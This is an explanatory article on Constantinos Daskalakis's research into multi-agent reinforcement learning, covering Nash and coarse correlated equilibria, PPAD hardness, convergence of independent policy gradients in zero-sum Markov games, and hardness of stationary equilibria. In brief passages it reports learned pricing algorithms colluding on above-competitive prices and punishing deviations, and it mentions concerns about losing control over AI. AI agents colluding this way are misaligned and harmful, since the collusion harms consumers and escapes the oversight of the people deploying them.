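# Constantinos Daskalakis on multi-agent reinforcement learning and equilibria in Markov games

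## Markov games, equilibria and agents that learn separately

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Examples include self-driving cars on the same road, trading programs in the same market and programs that play poker against each other. Each agent's reward, and the situation it faces next, depend on what the others do. The basic theoretical question is whether agents that each learn from their own experience settle into an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and if so, how long that takes.

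Constantinos Daskalakis, a professor of computer science at MIT, came to this question from the theory of computation. In 2006, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he proved with Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou that Nash equilibria, the standard kind of equilibrium, are PPAD-hard to compute, which is strong evidence that no efficient general method for finding them exists. He won the 2018 Nevanlinna Prize for his work on core questions in game theory and machine learning (*A Poet of Computation Who Uncovers Distant Truths*, Quanta Magazine, 2018).

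Two of his later papers concern agents in a changing environment. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, presented at NeurIPS in 2020, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) proved that two competing learners converge if one learns much more slowly than the other. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that when players' interests are not opposed, even a weak kind of equilibrium is hard to compute if their policies must stay fixed over time.

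### Games played once

The simplest games have no environment. Each player chooses one action at the same time, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. For example, two drivers meet at a crossing, and each can go or yield. Each cell below lists the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second driver goes | Second driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
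| First driver yields | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently randomized strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has three. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always yields. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11. A driver who goes then has an expected payoff of 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0, the same as for yielding, so neither has a reason to change. This third equilibrium is poor because both drivers average a payoff of zero and they collide about once in 121 meetings.

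The drivers do better with a traffic signal that lets each go half the time while the other yields. Each then earns 0.5 on average. A driver who commits in advance to going, whatever the signal shows, earns 1 half the time and loses 10 the other half, which averages −4.5. A driver who commits to yielding earns 0. Neither commitment beats 0.5, so the signal is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a possibly coordinated joint policy from which no player gains by committing in advance to a policy of their own. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the players randomize independently.

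The words "in advance" make the CCE a weak requirement. A player must decide whether to ignore the signal before seeing it, and some CCEs recommend actions that a player would rather refuse on hearing them. A correlated equilibrium rules that out by allowing deviations after the recommendation arrives. (The traffic signal passes this stricter test too, since a driver who sees red knows that the other has green.)

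These kinds of equilibrium differ greatly in how hard they are to find. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is easy to compute. Linear programming can efficiently find the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff for each player separately, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that the two guarantees match, so the strategies form an equilibrium. CCEs are also easy to compute in general-sum games, where players' interests may conflict, align or both. A CCE is a single probability distribution over combinations of actions, and the conditions it must satisfy are linear inequalities in those probabilities. A Nash equilibrium also requires that distribution to be a product of independent distributions, one for each player, which makes the problem nonlinear outside the zero-sum case.

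John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has what is now called a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty is in finding one. PPAD is a class of search problems like this, where a solution is guaranteed to exist. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang explain it in the slides for *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* through a problem called End-Of-The-Line. In this problem, a vast number of points are joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. The solver is given a point with an arrow out and none in, which starts a line. That line must stop somewhere, and the task is to find a point where a line stops. A small circuit computes the neighbours of any point, but the number of points is exponential in the size of the circuit, so following the line could take impractically long.

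A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including End-Of-The-Line. Nobody has proved that such methods don't exist, but most complexity theorists doubt that they do. PPAD-hardness also describes the worst case, so individual games can still be easy to solve. The drivers' game, for example, takes a minute by hand.

The difficulty of computing Nash equilibria also limits learning. If an efficient learning rule always brought players quickly to a Nash equilibrium, a computer could find one quickly by simulating the players. So no such rule exists for general games unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

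CCEs are much easier to find, because of a quantity called regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single policy in hindsight. Suppose that over 100 crossings the other driver yielded 95 times and went 5 times. Always going would have earned 95 − 50 = 45, so a driver who earned 40 has a regret of 5, or 0.05 per crossing. Many simple learning algorithms guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other players do.

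When every player uses such an algorithm, the record of joint play can be treated as a joint strategy in which a past round is picked at random and everyone repeats what they did in it. A player who instead commits to a fixed action while the others follow the record gains, by definition, at most that player's regret per round. If no player's regret per round exceeds ε, the record is therefore a CCE up to an error of ε. No one has to supply a signal, because the shared history correlates the players' actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies also approach a Nash equilibrium.

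Standard algorithms keep total regret after T rounds to roughly the square root of T, so the error falls like 1/√T. Reducing it to 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. Noah Golowich, a co-author of both papers on changing environments, said in *Interview with Noah Golowich* (Scallan, 2026) that his dissertation established the first near-optimal rate of convergence for a family of no-regret algorithms.

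All this concerns averages over the run, and the strategies in use at any given moment can behave quite differently. Daskalakis and colleagues note that if two players in a zero-sum game each follow the gradient of their own payoff with the same learning rate, their strategies may circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Only the average over the whole run then comes close. Last-iterate convergence, where the policies themselves approach equilibrium, is a stronger property and more useful to anyone who wants to deploy the final policy.

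### Adding states

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953 under the name of stochastic games. Players meet repeatedly, and their joint actions determine both their rewards and the next state. In the notation of Daskalakis and colleagues, a game consists of:

- a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take joint action a in state s;
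- a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player i, scaled to lie between −1 and 1;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution μ over starting states.

All players see the current state, act, collect their rewards and move on. The value of a joint policy π to player i, starting from state s, is the expected discounted reward:

Vᵢ(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + γ² rᵢ(s₃, a₃) + … ], with s₁ = s.

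The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average. With γ = 1/2, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first ten steps carry more than 99.9 per cent of the total, so an algorithm can stop the game early and change the value only slightly. The 2020 paper uses a stopping probability instead of a discount factor. The game ends at every step with probability at least ζ > 0, and the value is the expected sum of rewards until it ends. A game that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step weights future rewards exactly as a discount factor of γ does.

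A policy gives the probability of each action, and types of policy differ in the information those probabilities can depend on. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A nonstationary Markov policy can also depend on the step number, and a history-dependent policy can depend on everything that has happened so far.

If the drivers meet at the same crossing again and again, they are playing a Markov game with one state. Under stationary policies, each driver goes with the same probability every time. Under nonstationary policies, they can take turns, with the first driver going at odd steps and the second at even ones. With γ = 1/2, this is worth 2/3 to the first driver and 1/3 to the second, and neither gains by breaking the pattern. A driver with a history-dependent policy could go whenever the other went out of turn last time. Such policies are expressive but unwieldy, because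 each meeting has four possible outcomes and a policy must cover more than a million possible histories after ten meetings. This is why Shapley and most later researchers concentrated on Markov policies.

The definitions of equilibrium carry over with values in place of payoffs. A joint policy π is a CCE up to error ε if no player i can gain more than ε in Vᵢ, averaged over the starting distribution μ, by switching to a policy of their own while the others keep following π. It is a Nash equilibrium up to ε if, in addition, the players randomize independently in every state. A stricter "perfect" version of each requires this bound to hold from every starting state, not just on average. Letting the deviating player use history makes no difference, because once the others have fixed their Markov policies, that player faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which some Markov policy is always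 a best response.

Every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, and hence a stationary CCE. A one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state, so finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard in general Markov games as in general one-shot games. Zero-sum equilibria and CCEs are easy to find in one-shot games, but these results do not extend as simply to Markov games. In a one-shot game, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. In a Markov game, the same probabilities apply each time a state recurs and also affect which states come up, so the value need not be concave, meaning that a blend of two policies can do worse than the average of the two. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues point out in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) that standard no-regret methods reach a CCE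 efficiently when each agent's utility is concave in its own strategy, but that this does not hold without concavity.

### Central control and independent learning

One of the two broad ways to train several agents is centralized training, in which a single controller optimizes with respect to all the agents' policies at once. The familiar example is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The designer normally has to know in advance how many players there are and whether they compete or cooperate.

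In independent learning, each agent updates its policy using only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. It treats everything else, including the other learners, as a fixed environment, so it can operate without information about which other agents are present. But when one agent changes its policy, the rewards and transitions that the others experience also change, so the guarantees of single-agent learning no longer apply.

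Daskalakis and colleagues define independent learning for two players. In each episode, both players choose policies separately, the game runs until it stops, and each player sees the sequence of states, rewards and its own actions. Each player's memory is private and can hold only a constant number of past episodes and parameter vectors. Without that limit, the players could use their actions to pass information, reconstruct the whole game and solve it privately, so they would not really be learning independently. Daskalakis and colleagues concede that the restriction is hard to state exactly.

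Convergence would not by itself make the outcome good. Daskalakis's 2023 slides, *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, describe an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which two firms leave their prices to learning algorithms. The firms can communicate only by setting prices, observing their profits and adjusting. The algorithms nevertheless arrived at prices above the competitive level, presumably to society's detriment, and their learned policies punished deviations.

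### Daskalakis's own reasons

Daskalakis described his change of direction in an interview with Bhatia and Rashtchian (2021), in *ALT Highlights*. He had first studied equilibrium computation "for its fundamental applications in Game Theory and Economics" and for its links to other areas of mathematics. As machine learning moved towards settings with several agents, he said, "studying more general setups arising from nonconcave agent utilities becomes increasingly relevant". Deep learning had succeeded mostly with single agents, and he saw the multi-agent case as the next frontier. One example is the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. He told Communications of the ACM that the question of what happens in such settings was "mathematically fascinating, and practically important".

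In his 2023 slides, Daskalakis writes that gradient descent against gradient descent "is cyclic or chaotic", and that getting a good solution out of it is a hard engineering problem. He asks whether the trouble is intractability or merely the wrong method, and what "meaningful and practically attainable optimization targets" would look like. He also cautions that naively trained models are open to manipulation, that agents trained in isolation can behave badly when combined, and that the equilibria game theory relies on may not exist when utilities are not concave. He describes his own work on multi-agent reinforcement learning as "carving out what is feasible in this space".

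The first caveat on that list is that strategic behaviour does not emerge from standard training. His more recent remarks are slightly at odds with it. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*, paraphrases him as telling the Athens-Macedonian News Agency that today's models, whose training data include Sun Tzu and Machiavelli, can develop complex strategies and work together in teams. Greek accounts of the interview conflict on how he described the risk of losing control over AI. According to Ζαφειροπούλου, he called a complete loss of control hypothetical and unpredictable behaviour real, whereas the headline of Zachioti (2026), in *Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ): Ο κίνδυνος να χάσει ο άνθρωπος τον έλεγχο*, attributes to him the view that the loss of control itself is a real danger.

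## Two competing learners: convergence when one learns more slowly

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, one player tries to minimize a value V and the other tries to maximize it. The simplest way for them to learn independently is a policy gradient method, in which each player estimates from its own experience how V would change with its own policy, then adjusts that policy slightly in the favourable direction. Daskalakis and colleagues' convergence theorem is about two such learners, one of which takes much smaller steps than the other.

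### The learning rule

Each player keeps a table x with one row per state, where x(s, a) is the weight on action a in state s. To this the player adds some uniformly random play:

π(a | s) = (1 − κ) · x(s, a) + κ/A

Here A is the number of actions and κ is an exploration rate. With two actions and κ = 0.1, every action has a probability of at least 0.05.

1. Both players play until the game stops, and each adds up the rewards of the episode to get a total R.
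2. Each player estimates its gradient with REINFORCE, a formula that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It multiplies R by the sum, over all steps, of the gradient of log π(a | s). For this kind of table, that means adding R(1 − κ)/π(a | s) to the entry for (s, a) every time the player took action a in state s.
3. The minimizing player subtracts η_x times its estimate from its table, and the maximizing player adds η_y times its own. Each then replaces every row with the nearest valid probability distribution.

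Dividing by π(a | s) corrects for how rarely an action is chosen. An action with probability 0.05 is chosen about one time in twenty, so it gets twenty times the weight when it is. The estimate is right on average but noisy, with variance at most 24A²/(κζ⁴), where ζ is the minimum stopping probability. Without exploration (κ = 0), this bound would be infinite. Only the table carries over from one episode to the next.

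### Why equal learning rates fail

Take f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to minimize f and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients at the same rate η, then x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, and the squared distance from equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

So every step takes the players further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64 per cent in 100 steps. A smaller rate slows the spiral but does not reverse it. The same problem occurs in other games. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that a standard family of no-regret methods moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in a class of one-shot games with conflicting interests.

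Now suppose that x and y must stay between −1 and 1, as probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and that y moves 100 times as fast as x. While x is positive, y climbs to 1 and x drifts down towards 0. Once x crosses 0, y swings to −1 before x has gone far. If the steps are small, x eventually stays within about √(η_x/η_y) = 0.1 of equilibrium. But y keeps swinging between −1 and 1, so only the slower player stays near equilibrium.

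Anne Condon had found something similar in 1990, in games where only one player has a choice in each state. If both players repeatedly improved their policies against each other, they could cycle forever, but if one improved gradually while the other always played a best response, the process converged. A fast learner approximates a player who always plays a best response.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

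For a target error ε, Theorem 1 sets the slow player's step size η_x proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's step size η_y proportional to ε^6. The exploration rates are proportional to ε for the slow player and ε² for the fast one. At ε = 0.1, ignoring the constants of proportionality, the fast player's step size is about 30,000 times the slow player's.

If each of the slow player's N policies is tested against its strongest possible opponent after N episodes, the slow player does on average at most ε worse than at equilibrium. The theorem gives no guarantee for the fast player's policies or for the slow player's last one. To get a good policy for the fast player too, the players can run the procedure again with their roles switched, which doubles the number of episodes.

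This guarantee is weaker than last-iterate convergence but stronger than what equal learning rates provide, because with equal rates the policies can cycle, and every policy on the cycle can be far from equilibrium. In one-shot games, averaging the policies over the run solves this problem, but averaging depends on convexity, which Markov games lack. A guarantee about the individual policies is therefore more useful in Markov games.

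### How the proof works

Without convexity, a player following its gradient could in principle get stuck at a policy that no small change improves but a large change would. Daskalakis and colleagues first rule this out. They show that if the opponent's policy is fixed, a player's shortfall from its best response is at most

C_G · (G/ζ + 2κ/ζ³),

where G is the largest first-order improvement available, that is, how much the player would gain by moving to some other table if V were as steep all the way as it is at the current one. If G is close to zero and there is little exploration, the player is already close to a best response. This property is called gradient dominance, and it holds for both players.

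The minimax mismatch coefficient, C_G, accounts for the risk that a player never learns about states it rarely visits. The gradient weights each state by how often the current policies reach it. If a best response would spend half its time in a state where only 1 in 100 episodes begins, the ratio of these two frequencies is 50, and the gradient may understate the potential gain by roughly that factor. C_G is the largest such ratio when one player best-responds to the other's worst-case policy. It excludes states that no best responder would enter. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which episodes can never start in one of the states. A stricter measure covering all pairs of policies is infinite in this game, but C_G is finite because neither player's best response leads to that state.

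Gradient dominance was already known to hold for single agents, where it is enough to prove convergence. With two learners, each player's objective changes as the other updates its policy, and no existing theorem applied. The new argument concerns Φ(x), the value that the slow player gets from policy x against a best-responding opponent. The slow player's goal is to minimize Φ.

If the fast player best-responded in every episode, the slow player would be doing ordinary gradient descent on Φ. (Φ can have kinks where the best response jumps from one policy to another, so the proof works with a smoothed version.) To show that the fast player comes close enough to best-responding, the proof uses a smoothed measure of how well it is doing against the current slow policy. Each of the fast player's steps raises this measure by an amount proportional to η_y times its squared gradient, and the slow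 player's movement lowers it by at most an amount proportional to η_x. Since the measure cannot rise forever, the gradient must be small on average, provided η_x is much smaller than η_y and both are small enough to limit the noise. By gradient dominance, a small gradient means that the fast player is near a best response. Gradient dominance also implies that the slow player is near the minimum of Φ when it has nearly stopped making progress.

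### The cost, and an agreement in advance

The full version of the theorem gives the number of episodes as

N = O( max(A, B)^10.75 · S^1.25 · C_G^17.5 / (ε^12.5 · ζ^48.5) ),

where S is the number of states and A and B are the numbers of actions. Take the smallest interesting case, with one state (so C_G = 1), two actions each, ζ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives about 2 × 10^30 episodes before constants. Halving ε multiplies that by about 6,000, and halving ζ multiplies it by about 4 × 10^14.

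This number is a worst-case upper bound, not a forecast. Daskalakis and his coauthors write that they did not try to optimize it and that it can almost certainly be improved. They proved that it is polynomial, which no one had shown for independent policy gradient methods in these games. V-learning, a method published at about the same time, had a far better bound, although the policies it produces depend on the history of play.

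The players must also agree beforehand on who will learn slowly. This takes only one bit of information, but two copies of the same program playing a symmetric game cannot settle it from their own experience. Daskalakis and colleagues reserve the term "strongly independent" for methods that don't need assigned roles, and acknowledge that theirs does. Their abstract calls the two-timescale rule necessary, which is true for plain gradient steps, but some other kinds of update work without it.

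### The ratio game

One candidate is the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to step from its starting point. For f(x, y) = xy, if both players use the same constant learning rate η, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, so they spiral inwards. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that when V is convex for the minimizer and concave for the maximizer, the error of the last iterate falls like 1/√T after T steps, even with constraints, and that no better worst-case rate is possible for this method.

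Markov games fall outside that theory even with a single state. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate this with the ratio game, which John von Neumann studied in 1945. Its value is V(x, y) = xᵀRy / xᵀSy, where R holds the rewards for each pair of actions and S holds the probabilities that the game stops. Consider

R = [[−1, 0.1], [−0.1, 0]] and S = [[0.5, 0.5], [1, 1]],

where the minimizer picks the row and the maximizer picks the column. At the only equilibrium, both players use their second action and the value is 0.

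The usual proof for extragradient requires the Minty condition, ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every pair of policies z. Here F collects the minimizer's gradient and the negative of the maximizer's, and z* is normally an equilibrium. The condition means that small gradient steps never increase the distance to z*. Suppose both players start with their first action, where V = −1/0.5 = −2. The minimizer's gradient is (0, 3.8), which favors staying with the first action and contributes −3.8 to the Minty quantity. The maximizer's gradient is (0, 2.2), which favors switching to the second action and contributes +2.2. The total is −1.6, so the condition fails.

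The failure looks temporary in this game. Once the maximizer has switched, the minimizer also prefers its second action, which yields 0 instead of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In the paper's experiment, which used a stopping probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, extragradient readily converged from this same corner. A random search also found a ratio game where the condition fails arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Extragradient converged there too, but more slowly and with oscillations, and random games with several states gave similar results. These results led to Open Problem 1: does extragradient with a constant learning rate have last-iterate convergence in every ratio game whose stopping probability stays above some fixed positive number?

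Jelena Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Michael Jordan took a step towards an answer in 2021 by relaxing the Minty condition. As Böhm (2023), in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions*, recounts, they noticed that a particular ratio game satisfies a weaker requirement:

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2) · ‖F(z)‖².

Gradient steps may now lead away from z* where the gradient is large. At the corner above, ‖F‖² is about 19.3, so the condition allows the −1.6 if ρ is at least 0.17. If ρ is small enough, a version of extragradient with a trial step twice as long as the actual update converges. Böhm proved a similar result for a variant of optimistic gradient descent, which uses the previous gradient to anticipate the next and so needs only one gradient per step. Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues did the same for the standard version in *Meta-Learning in Games* (2023).

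However, these theorems guarantee a small gradient only at some iterate, not necessarily the last, and they apply to problems without constraints. Probabilities are constrained, so the gradient at an equilibrium need not be zero. In the game above, the minimizer's gradient at equilibrium is (0.1, 0), so a search for a point with zero gradient would miss the equilibrium. None of the later results discussed here solves Open Problem 1 as posed, and a literature search found no solution elsewhere.

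### Convergence with equal learning rates

The broader goal behind the open problem was a strongly independent method whose final policies are good. Researchers have reached that goal by other means, under an extra assumption about the game. The most recent result is in Zhang (2026), *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, where both players learn independently, with the same algorithm and rates, in one run without restarts.

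In Zhang's method, each player keeps a policy and an estimate w(s) of each state's value. The estimates turn the Markov game into a set of one-shot games, one per state, in which the payoff is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Each player improves its policy for a state whenever play reaches that state. A regularization term, which the algorithm gradually weakens, keeps action probabilities away from zero and damps the cycling. The estimates change only after play has visited every state at least once, and then only by a small capped amount, so that the one-shot games stay nearly fixed while the players learn them.

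The two timescales are now within each player, which updates its policy quickly and its estimates slowly, so the players don't have to agree on which of them learns more slowly. They do share some information implicitly, because both see the same states and each can work out the other's payoff by changing the sign of its own. Their separate estimates therefore coincide without any communication.

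Zhang measures error by the duality gap from the worst starting state. This gap is the sum of what each of the two players could gain by deviating. The table below covers earlier methods by Wei and colleagues (2021), Cai and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2024). Wei and colleagues used a decentralized form of optimistic gradient descent. The table's last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

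| Method | Policies covered | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10^8 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | policies in every round, with high probability | slightly worse than t^(−1/9) | over 10^9 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | final policies, on average | t^(−1/8) | 10^8 |
| Zhang, 2026 | policies in every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10^4 |

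Zhang's bound also contains the factor (A + B)/(1 − γ)^(9/4). For the one-state case with ζ = 0.5, the 2020 bound gave 2 × 10^30 episodes. With γ = 0.5 in place of ζ = 0.5, Zhang's bound, including this factor, gives roughly 10^9 rounds before constants. That is still a lot for a game with two actions each, but it is a large improvement over six years.

The drawback is the assumption that every state stays reachable. Whatever stationary policies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other must be below some finite limit. All four methods in the table rely on a condition of this kind. It excludes any game in which a player can permanently avoid part of the environment, whereas the 2020 theorem allows such games as long as C_G is finite.

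Convergence is much faster if the players don't have to learn independently. Li (2026), in *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, gives a procedure that treats both players identically. Its error shrinks geometrically, so each further digit of accuracy takes about the same number of iterations. The procedure evaluates the current pair of policies exactly, solves a regularized one-shot game in every state, and repeats with weaker regularization. Without regularization, it can cycle. It also requires knowledge of the whole game and control of both policies.

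*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) also makes progress on games with more than two players, specifically those in which players interact in pairs and all their payoffs sum to zero. It cites recent lower bounds for a broad class of learning rules as a sign that fast last-iterate convergence depends on special structure.

### Policy gradients in games with hidden information

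Practitioners had long assumed that plain policy gradient methods do badly in zero-sum games with hidden information, such as poker, and that these games need algorithms based on game theory. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Two of the nine authors are at MIT, and the team presented the work at a machine learning conference in April 2026.

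They used a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each of the five games has between 6 and 27 million situations in which a player may have to act. They wrote software that computes a policy's exact exploitability in these games, meaning the average winnings of the best possible opponent against it. Previous studies had mostly measured exploitability in much smaller games or had programs play each other, which gives results that are hard to interpret when program A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

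The comparison covered seven algorithms that train neural networks. Three were generic policy gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), three were based on classical game-theoretic procedures, and the last, R-NaD, is a less standard policy gradient method designed for games. Each algorithm ran on each game with 50 settings and 3 random seeds per setting, and the best 5 settings were then rerun with 10 new seeds. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

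The generic policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. R-NaD and NFSP, one of the game-theoretic algorithms, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The other two game-theoretic algorithms were mostly uncompetitive. Co-author Samuel Sokota told Nadis (2026, *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*) that "it had been pretty much taken for granted" that specialized algorithms were right for this setting. He said the field overlooked this partly because it had not done the engineering needed for rigorous evaluation.

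These results are encouraging for policy gradients, but they don't test the 2020 theorem. In that theorem, both players see the full state, keep a table of probabilities and learn separately. In the experiments, the players had hidden information and used neural networks, and the researchers trained them through self-play and chose the settings by measuring exploitability from outside. The successful methods limited the size of each update and rewarded randomness in the policy, more strongly than is usual for single agents, and did not rely on one player learning slowly. This approach is closer to the regularization in Zhang's algorithm, but there is no proof that the methods converge in this form.

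Rudolph and colleagues caution that their result may not generalize, because four of their five games are similar and they tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, although dozens of variants exist. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so a longer run might have changed the ranking.

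## Why equilibria in stationary policies are hard to compute

The convergence results for two competing learners depend on their having exactly opposed interests. In general-sum games, the natural target is the CCE, which is easy to compute in one-shot games even though Nash equilibria are not. In 2022, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that CCEs are also hard to compute in Markov games if the policies must be stationary.

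### The two hardness theorems

Both theorems hold even for two-player turn-based games with a discount factor of 1/2. In a turn-based game, each state has a single controller, whose action alone determines the next state and both players' rewards in the current one. S is the number of states, and ε and c are fixed positive constants.

| Theorem | Type of stationary CCE | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
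| 3.1 | Perfect: no player gains more than the error by deviating, whatever the starting state | ε | PPAD-hard |
| 3.2, first part | Non-perfect: the gain is averaged over the starting distribution | c/S | PPAD-hard |
| 3.2, second part | Non-perfect | ε | PPAD-hard under the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture |

These conditions make the hardness result strong. Near-optimal stationary policies are easy to find with one player, so two is the smallest number of players for which the problem could be hard. With a discount factor of 1/2, rewards after the first ten steps barely matter, so the difficulty does not come from planning far ahead. Because ε stays the same as the game grows, Theorem 3.1 rules out even an algorithm that runs in time S^(1/ε), which is polynomial in S for any fixed ε.

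The theorems also limit learning, as PPAD-hardness does in one-shot games. The version for non-perfect equilibria matters more for learning, because if play almost never reaches some state, no learner can find out what to do there, and so a learning algorithm can't be expected to find a perfect equilibrium anyway.

### Why correlation stops helping

In a one-shot game, a CCE can coordinate simultaneous moves, as the traffic signal does for the two drivers, but a turn-based game has no simultaneous moves to coordinate. Only the controller's action has any effect in each state, so if a joint policy correlates the players' actions, they could instead draw them independently, with the same individual probabilities, without changing any reward, transition or gain from deviating. Any stationary CCE of a turn-based game can therefore be converted into a Nash equilibrium this way.

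A signal cannot link moves at different times either, because a stationary policy uses fresh randomness at every step and does not depend on earlier signals.

Linear programming does not work for stationary CCEs because the value of a policy involves products of probabilities from different states, such as the chance of moving to a state times the chance of a particular action there. An algorithm that finds stationary CCEs in all Markov games would also find Nash equilibria in turn-based ones, so to show that stationary CCEs are hard to find, it is enough to prove that Nash equilibria are hard to find in turn-based games.

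### From circuits to games

The proof starts from generalized circuits. Each node of such a circuit holds a number between 0 and 1, and each gate sets the number at one node. There are three types of gate:

- a constant gate sets its output to 0 or 1;
- a weighted-sum gate sets its output to ξx + ζy, cut off at 0 and 1, where x and y are the inputs and the weights ξ and ζ lie between −1 and 1;
- a comparison gate outputs 1 if x is smaller than y by at least ε and 0 if it is larger by at least ε, with any output allowed in between.

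Generalized circuits can contain many interlocking loops, so a computer can't always evaluate the gates in order. For example, a gate that computes 1 − x and feeds the result back into x forces x to be 1/2. The task is to find numbers that satisfy all the gates at once. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding one is PPAD-hard, even if every gate may be off by some small constant ε.

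Daskalakis and colleagues turn such a circuit into a game. Each node becomes a state with two actions, 0 and 1, and the number at the node becomes the probability that the state's controller plays action 1. Stationarity matters here because a stationary policy has only one such probability per state, so every gate that uses the node gets the same number. Each gate becomes a gadget, a few states whose rewards and transitions force any approximate equilibrium to compute the gate approximately. The gadgets resemble those in the 2006 proof that Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

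A gadget for averaging two numbers can use two input states, a helper state that player A controls, and an output state that player B controls. Suppose the input states hold 0.2 and 0.6, and play ends after either of them.

- From the helper state, A can go to the output state or to an input state picked at random. A earns 1 if the controller there plays action 1.
- B earns 1 each time A chooses the inputs and loses 1 each time A chooses the output.
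- In the output state, action 0 ends the game. Action 1 leads to the helper state with probability 1/10 and otherwise ends the game.

A earns 0.4 on average by going to the inputs. If B plays action 1 with probability 0.7, A does better by going to the output state. B then loses whenever play returns to the helper state, so B's best reply is never to play action 1, and the output falls to 0. If B plays action 1 with probability 0.1, A prefers the inputs, B gains from returning to the helper state, and the output rises to 1. In the only equilibrium, A is indifferent and chooses each option half the time, which makes B indifferent too. With a discount factor of 1/2, the output is then about 0.396. This is slightly below 0.4 because A may get a second turn after visiting the output state, but the circuit problem allows small errors.

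Joining the gadgets would be straightforward if each state had its own player, but when two players control all the states, a player's rewards from different gadgets can conflict. For example, in a comparison gate, the output player chooses which of two input states to visit and earns 1 if action 1 is played there. If that player also controls one of the input states, they have an incentive to play action 1 there, whatever number the circuit requires. Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit as an equivalent one with a "valid coloring", which lets them divide the states between two players without such conflicts. An approximate perfect equilibrium of the resulting game then gives a solution to the original circuit.

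### Average error and the PCP for PPAD conjecture

Every gate works in a perfect equilibrium because the gain from deviating is small in every state, but some gates may fail in a non-perfect one. If the game is equally likely to start in any of its S states and the average gain is at most c/S, the gains add up to at most c. No single state's gain can then exceed c, so all the gates still work. This is the idea behind the first part of Theorem 3.2. The condition is demanding, since with 10,000 states and c = 0.01, the average gain must be at most one millionth.

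If the average error only has to be below a constant ε, a tenth of the states could each have an error of almost 10ε, and the gates there might compute wrong values. A proof of hardness in this case requires that even satisfying most of the gates is hard. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which implies that for some constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find numbers that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates up to an error of ε. The conjecture is named after the PCP theorem, which implies that for some problems in NP, satisfying nearly all the constraints is as hard as satisfying all of them.

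The exact choice of gates matters little, since *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that several versions of the conjecture are equivalent. The fraction δ does matter, because *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit values of δ above which some versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

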